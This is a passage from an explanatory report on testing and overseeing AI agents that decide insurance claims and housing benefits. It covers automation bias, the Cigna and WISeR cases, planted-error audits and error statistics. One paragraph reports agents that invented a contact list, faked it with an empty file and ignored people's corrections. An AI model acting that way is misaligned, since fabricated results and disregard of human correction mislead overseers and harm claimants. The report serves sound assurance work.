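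In insurance, by contrast, *InsClaimBench* found that experts decided far more claims correctly than any model, though the experts had the advantage of seeing the rules. Appeals are also a weak safeguard because, as Green argues, they put the burden on people already harmed by a wrong decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* shows that patients and doctors rarely appeal when insurers refuse advance approval for care, even though insurers reverse a considerable share of the refusals that are appealed.

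Automatic approval with human review of refusals looks the easiest of the three to defend for small, uniform payments. But it protects claimants only if reviewers check the refusals rather than just sign them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's article is an early and full explanation of why human review might not work. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful".

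He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies give false comfort, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool on the basis of a safeguard that doesn't work, and front-line staff then take the blame for the tool's mistakes.

Reviewers sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes override them badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode the recommendations of risk-scoring tools, typically to detain people the tools would have released. But an evaluation in Allegheny County found that child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and *The Promises and Perils* cites other studies in which caseworkers did the same.

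Green's evidence comes from risk scores, facial recognition and older automation. A language model also writes out its reasons, which could help or mislead a reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. But explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A page reference to the hospital's letter should therefore help a reviewer more than a persuasive paragraph about it.

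Green wants an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human reviewer.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about health care. They describe human oversight as more symbolic than protective, partly because clinicians lack the time and freedom to question an algorithm's output. They propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems. The viewpoint presents no new experiment and doesn't measure how often reviewers fail.

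### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads to errors of commission, where the reviewer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the reviewer misses a problem the machine did not flag.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Overturning a draft decision in claims work often takes extra effort too, because the reviewer has to write reasons, whereas accepting it takes one click.

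*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong advice reverses a right judgment. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing advice from an AI system that was not a language model. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts moved their estimates across the important 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38.

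The 38 reversals are about 7% of all 560 assessments, which include cases in which the AI was right. An insurer needs to know how often reviewers give way when the AI is wrong, and in this study that share must be higher than 7%. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave way, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests, so these findings are only descriptive.

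Automation bias may be weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. The studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Experienced claims staff may also be less prone to it, although a handler with a long queue may have as much reason to hurry as an online worker.

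A system that is usually right is hard to supervise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged an AI system's answers, and concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who know the system is usually, but not always, correct. A claims reviewer who has just read 50 sound drafts is in the same position as these judges when the 51st contains an error.

According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false verdict from an earlier screening step can change an AI reviewer's decision even when the reviewer can inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the earlier verdict's influence also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the reviewer to ignore it may leave some of the reviewer's mistakes uncorrected.

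None of these experiments tested claims handlers or benefits officers on decisions from a team of agents. They show that reviewers defer to wrong advice in some conditions, but they can't establish what share of wrong decisions reviewers in a particular claims office would catch.

### Cigna: a signature on every denial

The best-known dispute over superficial review concerns the US health insurer Cigna and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process. PxDx flags claims whose diagnosis codes do not meet Cigna's coverage policy for the procedure, and a company doctor, called a medical director, signs off on the denial. The case is relevant here because a person approved each denial, although PxDx is not a multi-agent system and Cigna (2025), in its answer to the lawsuit, denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

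In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Patients sued Cigna in California that July. They alleged that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). But if one director rejected 60,000 claims in a month of 160 working hours, the director spent at most 9.6 seconds on each, on average.

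The evidence the doctors saw may matter more than how long they spent on each case. According to Cigna, they could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. ProPublica reported that they did not open the patient's file. A doctor who looks only at the codes can confirm that they don't match, but can't discover that the clinic entered the wrong code or that the patient needed the test for another reason.

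Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap services, and that its doctors overturn denials on appeal if they receive evidence that the service was necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement from Cigna that the review happens after treatment, so no one goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra.

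In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case against Cigna but let some plaintiffs proceed with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Drozd wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plan's plain language. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, and no court has found that they are true.

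Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable that runs into 2027. On 30 October the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### WISeR: Medicare's six-state test

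In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections for pain. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, a doctor can either request approval before providing one of these services or go through a review before payment.

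Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* describes a trial in which one private company in each state uses AI to assess requests against Medicare's existing rules, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. Critics call the companies' tools black boxes, and public accounts don't show whether any of them uses a team of language-model agents.

Use of the services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. By June, spinal injections had dropped by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the study measures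 the programme's effect on use but not whether its refusals were correct.

The Texas figures suggest that clinicians there review requests rather than just sign off on them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests are approved on first submission, and 84% after physician review at Cohere Health, the company that runs the programme there. If both figures cover the same requests, more than half of those not approved at first were approved later. Some may have been approved because the doctor's office sent more documents rather than because a reviewer caught an error.

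Private Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92% of requests at least in part in 2024. CMS said it expected some difference, particularly at the start. An older approval programme in traditional Medicare is perhaps a better comparison, although it covers different services. Its contractors approved just under 75% of 207,000 requests in the 2023 financial year, and an audit found their reviews 99% accurate, according to PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*.

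Other states look worse. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, the company for Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. CMS ordered Virtix to correct its performance because it was late. As the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out, the findings did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

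Delay harms people even when their requests are eventually approved, and approval rates don't measure that harm. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, after ten hours of driving in total. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an Ohio urology executive estimated that requests took two weeks instead of the planned 72 hours. CMS says it wants to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

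The companies also have a financial interest in the result. Under CMS's published payment rules, a company can earn money for refusing a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria, unless someone overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal. An explanatory sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, lists safeguards: doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and CMS can cut the payments of a company that makes inaccurate decisions or remove it. But if a patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company may keep the money.

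### How routing shapes the outcome

Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, argues in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that US health insurers' AI "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Only those cases reach someone who can refuse them. She accepts that insurers are technically correct when they say, as they often do, that AI never denies a claim. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, for example, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether patients get approval for care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements.

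Suppose two clinics each submit 1,000 valid claims. The system reads clinic A's records easily and automatically approves 900 of its claims. It reads clinic B's record format badly and approves only 600. Doctors review the rest and wrongly refuse 10% from each clinic. Clinic A's patients receive 10 wrongful denials and clinic B's receive 40, even though a person signed every denial.

A reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot notice this pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly say that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to particular groups of patients.

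Insurers can reasonably reply that if doctors reviewed all 2,000 claims with the same 10% error rate, each clinic's patients would receive 100 wrongful denials. Automatic approval has made both groups better off and spared most patients a wait. Cohere describes its technology as automating approvals and never denying care.

The reply holds only if the doctors judge the claims that the system holds back as fairly as they did when they reviewed every claim. If they start to treat each held claim as suspect and wrongly refuse 30% of the valid ones, clinic B's patients receive 120 wrongful denials, more than they would without automation. An insurer can test for this by adding some claims that the system would have approved automatically to the review queue, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counting how many they refuse.

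### What workable review requires

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which names four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The same conditions suit claims and benefits decisions, but a deployer has to put them into practice.

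The reviewer should see the original evidence. In the medical claim from *InsClaimBench*, a summary that left out the accident would lead even a careful reviewer to sign a wrongful refusal. If each extracted fact links to its place in the document, the reviewer can check it quickly. The reviewer also needs the pages that no agent cited, because a link to the treatment date will not lead them to an accident report that the extraction agent missed.

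A deployer should work out how long it takes to read a file properly and set the daily caseload from that. A reviewer with 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. A long run of refusals signed within seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files, though a reviewer can also leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

Reviewers must be free in practice to overturn the system's decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Staff under such a target could formally disagree with the algorithm but would risk punishment for doing so often. The review process should also make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing, for example by requiring a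 short reason for either.

Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Judging the whole decision first would take up much of the time that the system saves, so a deployer might ask only for the fact that decides the case, such as the monthly income or the treatment date. Reviewers can still be misled, as the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* were when they abandoned 38 correct initial estimates after seeing wrong advice. But the record shows each time a reviewer changes their mind, so over-reliance can be measured.

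Finally, the deployer should insert mistakes, such as a dropped exception or a misread pay period, into files with known answers and mix those files into the ordinary queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Someone has to remove these files before a letter or payment goes out. The mistakes should resemble those the agents actually make, because reviewers may spot invented errors more easily. The deployer should also include correct drafts with known answers to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

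If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. If a review costs 20 dollars and an uncaught error costs 2,000 dollars, a decision is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above a threshold of about 1.2% to 1.8%. If reviewers catch only 5 of the 50, the threshold rises to 10%, and the deployer would probably do better to spend the money on fixing the agents or giving the reviewers more time.

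## What must be shown before the system decides real cases?

A deployer can measure how well the reviewers catch errors by planting some. It also has to test the agents, the code and the reviewers together, and finish most of this testing before the system decides real cases.

The example here is a fictional city housing benefit that helps low-income tenants with the rent. The city receives 1,000 applications a month and refuses about 100. It wants agents to read the tenancy agreements and payslips, and code to apply the income limit and calculate the award. The system would approve clear claims by itself, and a caseworker would decide every proposed refusal.

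### Permitted cases and tolerable errors

The city should first write down which cases the system may decide. It might permit new applications from tenants with ordinary wages, and exclude the self-employed, people in temporary accommodation and anyone whose landlord disputes the tenancy. A narrow list can make approval easier. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that risk assessors often won't approve agents with a broad remit, because nobody can list everything the agents might do. The system also has to recognise the excluded cases, so the test files must include some.

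The city then sets separate limits for wrongful denials, wrongful approvals and wrong amounts before it sees any results. It should know how often its caseworkers make the same mistakes. If they wrongly deny 3% of eligible tenants, a 5% limit would allow the system to make more wrongful denials than they do.

An error rate counts an award that is five dollars too low the same as a refusal that leads to an eviction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. The city could therefore add an absolute condition. For example, it could stop the release if the system delays even one household with an eviction notice and no person has read the file.

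### Reference decisions

The test needs case files with known right answers. Two experts who had no part in building the system should decide each case separately, without seeing the system's output, and a third should settle disagreements. Where the rules allow two readings, the answer key should accept both.

The blind expert check in *InsClaimBench* is a reasonable example to follow. Chance-corrected agreement within its two pairs of experts was 0.82 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This work is slow. Each expert judged more than 5,000 rules, and the paper reports pay equivalent to 35 days' work. If that figure is per expert, each one reviewed about six claims a day.

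Skipping this step is risky even with a published test. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them.

The experts should base their checks on the law, because a checklist drawn from the system's configuration would miss whatever the configuration left out. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which covers insurance among other industries, took its 125 legal checks from statutes and regulations instead of from the system's own description of its field. The same study used a language model to judge the results, which is much cheaper than using experts. But Reid and colleagues warn that a model judge can share the errors of the agents it judges, so experts should at least check a sample of its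 verdicts.

The city should split the files into two parts, one that builders use to adjust the system and a held-out part that they don't see until the end. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method from the company Scale AI, requires the deployer to freeze the system and its review policy before looking at the held-out results. If the deployer then changes the policy, it needs new held-out cases, because adjusting the system until the same 500 files come out right shows only that it fits those files.

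### Agents, handovers and the whole system

Testing each agent alone is easier than testing the agents together. The tester checks the extraction agent by comparing every fact it records with the experts' reading of the documents.

Handovers between agents need their own tests. Suppose a tenant pays 200 dollars a week in rent. The extraction agent correctly records the rent as 200 dollars, but the calculation step reads it as monthly rent. The agent and the calculation step would each pass their own tests, and the tenant would get far too little. To find such faults, the tester can run the calculation twice on each case, once with the experts' facts and once with the extraction agent's message. If only the second run fails, the fault lies in the message or in how the calculation step reads it.

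Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system as well, starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more of each as trust grows. They also recommend checking whether one person's data leaks into another's case, using test runs as long as the real work.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents in public-service scenarios, and the main failures were omitted work and documents that contradicted the records. Agents with discretion read the files and did nothing, while agents with an instruction acted without reading. Good behaviour on full files did not show that the agents would behave well on nearly empty ones. The city should therefore test the agents in the environment where they will work, include some nearly empty applications, and count inaction on a claim as a failure.

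The whole system includes the caseworkers. Chatrath and colleagues express its reliability as

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases the system decides alone, *a* is its accuracy on those, and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. If the system decides 70% of claims alone and gets 98% of them right, the caseworkers must get about 95% of the others right to reach 97% overall. That may be difficult, because the cases that reach them are probably harder than average.

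In one trial on audits of hospital records, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 cases. Each model's stated confidence determined which cases went to a person, so a model whose confidence is a better guide to its errors needs less review. A 76% target is far too low for housing benefit decisions.

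### Repeating, changing and breaking the cases

Some wrong decisions appear only when the system processes the same file twice. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models and set randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, because small numerical differences on the supplier's computers can change a model's output. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent.

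Five runs will miss many unstable cases. If the system approves a particular claim 90% of the time, there is about a 59% chance that all five runs agree. With 20 runs, that falls to 12%. The city could run every test file five times, then rerun 20 times any file that is near a limit or has poor documents. A file that flips between approval and refusal should go to a caseworker even if the majority answer is right.

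A related test is whether rewording changes the result. In the same study, most models handled technical failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. An applicant who writes "I got laid off" should get the same result as one who writes "my employment ended".

Counterfactual pairs test whether the decision follows the facts. For the housing benefit, one pair might have incomes a dollar below and a dollar above the limit, and the decision should change. Another pair might differ only in the applicant's name, and the decision should stay the same. The models in *InsClaimBench* often failed on both kinds of change, so the city needs many pairs for each rule.

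Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The tester can remove a payslip, stop an agent partway through its task, delay a reply, or make two sources contradict each other. The system passes if it recovers the right facts or sends the case to a person. The worst result is a silent failure, in which the system issues an ordinary-looking decision despite the fault.

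Agents appear to have more trouble with plausible bad data than with tools that fail outright. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each kind of tool failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of bad data. Some of the models were small and old, such as GPT-4.1 mini, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, and it gets no such warning with a payslip from the wrong year.

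Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with its name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people kept telling them there were none. A tester could put an empty file called "tenancy agreement" in an application and see whether any agent opens it.

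### How many cases are enough?

If a share *p* of refusals is wrong, the chance of finding no error in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on *p* when the checks find no error. If experts check 300 refusals and find no error, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. To claim with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong, it needs about 3,000 checked refusals with no error, and considerably more if the experts find even one.

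| Wrong refusals found | 95% upper bound | Checks needed to claim under 1% | Checks needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | about 630 | about 6,300 |

At 100 refusals a month, the city would need two and a half years to collect 3,000. If two experts each checked every file, at six files a day, the work would take 1,000 expert days, although checking a refusal may be quicker than judging every rule. A city of this size can realistically show that fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong, but it should not promise fewer than 1 in 1,000.

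A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) tested the checking agent in a diabetes-screening system on 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims, and the agent raised no false alarms on the supported ones. With only 20 supported claims, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. According to the paper, the test does not establish reliability in real clinics.

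The formula gives the share of refusals that are wrong, which differs from the share of eligible people who are refused. In the earlier example of 10,000 insurance claims, 33% of refusals were wrong, but only 5% of eligible people were refused. To estimate the share of eligible people who are refused, the city has to sample people who were owed the benefit, including those whose claims the system approved.

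The checks must also be independent. Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one case as new cases, so running 300 files ten times still gives a sample of 300. Files that resemble each other also count for less. If 3,000 refusals come from 100 landlords with 30 tenants each, and errors within a landlord's group have a correlation of 0.05, the sample is equivalent to about 1,200 independent refusals.

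### Testing for discrimination

High overall accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the system decides 10,000 applications, 200 of which come with documents in another language. If it is right on 98% of the other 9,800 but only 70% of those 200, its overall accuracy is still 97.4%, even though 60 of the 200 applicants get the wrong decision.

Finding such differences takes large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between denial rates of 10% and 12%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the city needs about 3,800 people in each group. It needs about 680 per group for 10% against 15%, and nearly 15,000 for 10% against 11%. If a minority has only 400 applicants, the city can't reliably distinguish a denial rate below about 15% from the majority's 10%, however many people are in the majority. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be little evidence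 that the rates are equal, so the city should publish the range of differences consistent with the data.

Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If the city compares 20 groups that it treats identically, about one will look different by chance at the 5% level. The city should name its main comparisons in advance and treat differences found in any others as leads to investigate.

Comparing groups' wrongful denial rates among people who were owed the benefit is a more useful test for discrimination than comparing their overall denial rates. Overall rates can differ without discrimination, because one group may contain more people over the income limit, and they can be equal even when there is discrimination. The experts have to decide the cases to establish who was owed the benefit.

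Many agencies do not record ethnicity, religion or disability. The city could ask applicants in a voluntary survey and keep the answers from the agents and caseworkers. People who distrust the city may not reply, however. The city could also use facts already on file, such as the language of the form or whether the applicant used an interpreter.

Another method estimates ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, as US financial regulators have done in lending cases. Mistakes in the estimate make real differences look smaller. If two equally large groups have denial rates of 10% and 12%, and the method assigns 80% of people in each group correctly, the measured rates are 10.4% and 11.6%. The city would then need about 10,700 people in each group to detect the difference, instead of 3,800.

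Counterfactual pairs need no records of protected characteristics and far fewer cases, because each file serves as its own comparison. The tester could take 500 applications and change only the name. If the decision changed in 40 pairs, 30 times against the minority name and 10 times in its favour, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries. But these pairs detect only a direct response to the name. They would miss a system that misreads payslips from one employer whose workers mostly belong to a minority.

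### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the system processes live applications while caseworkers still make every decision. They should not see its output, or their decisions will no longer be independent of it.

Over three months, the city would receive 3,000 applications. If staff and system disagree on 240, experts should decide all 240. They should also check a random sample of the 2,760 agreements, since staff and system may both be wrong. If they check 300 and find no error, up to 1% of the agreements, or about 28 applications, could still have the wrong result.

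Shadow running tests the system on live files, which have the blurred scans and missing pages that invented files lack. But the system can't contact applicants during shadow running, so if it would have asked for another payslip, nobody learns whether the applicant would have sent one. Shadow running also can't show what caseworkers will do once the system's drafts appear on their screens.

In the next stage, caseworkers should therefore see the drafts but still decide every claim themselves. After that, the system could approve a random 10% of the permitted claims by itself, and later all of them. Random selection lets the city compare the automated claims with similar ones that staff decided. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent reach minimum scores before it moves from a pilot to full use, and that the minimums be stricter where no person checks the output.

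Each stage needs written conditions for stopping. Suppose experts check 100 refusals a month against the 1% limit. If the true rate is exactly 1%, they will find three or more errors in about 8% of months, and four or more in about 2%. The city might investigate at three and stop at four. Over a year, a system exactly at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one month with three or more errors, so staff should expect some investigations that find nothing new.

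Stopping the system also requires people who can take over its work. If the city cuts its caseworkers as soon as the pilot succeeds, it may keep a faulty system running because it no longer has the staff to handle 1,000 applications a month.

### What to retest after a change

Test results apply to the version that produced them. A small change to one agent can affect all the agents that use its output, so every change needs at least a short test of the whole system.

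| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The model behind an agent | The agent's own tests, its handovers, repeat runs, and whether it now makes the same errors as its checker |
| The instructions to an agent | The agent's own tests, counterfactual pairs and reworded files |
| A tool or data source | Dates, units, missing values and the response to a failure |
| A rule in the code | Cases just above and below each limit, and past cases that should stay the same |

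*AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the instructions together as the riskiest kind of update. If results get worse, nobody can tell which change caused it. The city should test each change separately, then both together.

A new rule can affect claims it was not meant to cover. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for an invoice system in which experts correct errors by adding rules. Ordinary code checks that a new rule matches the case that prompted it, then looks for unintended matches in a sample of past cases. If it finds any, a language model narrows the rule, up to three times. An expert must approve the rule, and the system backs up the old rules before it saves the new one. The paper reports no accuracy results. The sample may also be too small, since a type of household that makes up 0.5% of applications has a 37% chance of being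 absent from 200 past cases.

Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten suppliers over more than four months. The researchers requested one word fragment each time and looked for shifts in the probabilities that the model assigned to it. They found 29 services with a total of 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities doesn't show that decisions got worse, and the method works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities.

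The city can check for harmful changes by running the same set of files every night and comparing the decisions. If a change breaks 2% of cases, a set of 150 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards. This works for updates that the supplier announces, but after an unannounced change the new model is already live, and the city can only send claims back to caseworkers while it retests.

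### An assurance case for the housing benefit

An assurance case connects all these results in one argument. The city's top claim might be that, for the next 12 months, the system and its caseworkers are accurate and fair enough to decide new applications from tenants with ordinary wages. Each sub-claim comes with evidence, an assumption, and a finding that would defeat it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
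|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides only permitted cases | It sent all 300 excluded test cases to staff | The form reveals who is self-employed | It decides a self-employed person's claim alone |
| Fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong | Experts found no error in 300 random refusals | A tribunal would read the rules as the experts do | One error in the 300, or a contrary ruling |
| Fewer than 2% of approvals are wrong | Experts found no error in 150 random approvals | Employers' records are correct | One error in the 150 |
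| Identical files get the same decision | 300 files gave stable results over 20 runs each | The live settings match the test settings | A live file flips when staff rerun it |
| No group fares worse without good reason | Name and language pairs, and wrongful denials by language of form | Language is a fair guide to ethnic origin | Changes in the pairs go mostly against one group |
| Caseworkers catch wrong proposals | They caught enough planted errors | Caseloads stay at the level of the trial | The catch rate falls as the queue grows |
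| The city will notice changes | The nightly files caught test changes | The files resemble current claims | Complaints reveal a change that the files missed |

The top claim could be false even if all seven sub-claims are true. For example, someone who gives up on a confusing online form never receives a refusal, so they aren't counted in any row. The argument should include reasons why these sub-claims are enough, and a critic should examine those reasons first.

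The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is fit tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) gives an example. It examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, and found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined its safety case.

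Defenders answer that someone independent should attack the argument. For the housing benefit, the city could pay a tenants' advice service and an outside tester to look for the findings in the last column. They would need the files, enough time and the power to delay the launch, and their pay should not depend on the result. Appointing an independent adviser isn't enough, because the Nimrod safety case had one and the review criticised that adviser for failing to do its job. A list of the objections raised and what the city changed in response would be better evidence of real challenge. A plain test report can suffer from the same bias as an assurance case, and its assumptions are less likely to be written down. The criticism is therefore a stronger argument for independent challenge than for abandoning assurance cases.

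### What voluntary standards ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four functions: governing an organisation's AI work, mapping the context and risks of each use, measuring those risks, and managing them. The framework calls for testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

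ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It would help the city consider people who never finish the form.

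The framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026 deals most directly with agents. Under it, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026). A May update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Organisations should also release agents gradually, keep testing them and have a way to take faulty ones offline (Blockport, *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces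 New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

None of these documents sets a maximum rate of wrongful denials for a housing benefit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation has a process for managing AI and follows it. The certifier doesn't recheck a sample of decided claims to count the errors. A city could follow a careful procedure to set its error limit at 20%, stay within that limit, and earn the certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate in a vendor's bid should still ask how many denials independent experts checked and how many they found to be wrong.

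## What records and audits allow outsiders to check the decisions?

To check whether the city should have paid a particular tenant, an outsider has to reconstruct the tenant's case, possibly a year later, when the caseworker has left and the supplier has replaced the model. The outsider can do this only if the city has kept the right records from the first day. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show whether the decision in an individual case was right.

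### What a decision record must hold

Suppose the city refuses a tenant because her income is over the limit, and she replies that the system misread her payslip. The record of the decision should contain the following:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Source documents | The files exactly as she sent them, with the time each arrived |
| Extracted facts | Each value with its unit, document and page, such as "1,000 dollars, every two weeks, payslip, page 1" |
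| Rules | The version of the code and the income limit in force that day |
| Models | The model and settings behind each agent |
| Prompts | The full text each agent received, including text copied from documents |
| Tool results | What each database or search returned, including errors and empty results |
| Messages between agents | Every message, with its sender, recipient and time |
| Overrides and retries | The earlier result, the new one, and who or what changed it |
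| Reviewer's actions | The pages the caseworker opened, and their judgment before and after seeing the draft |
| Notice | The letter as the city sent it, with the date and address |

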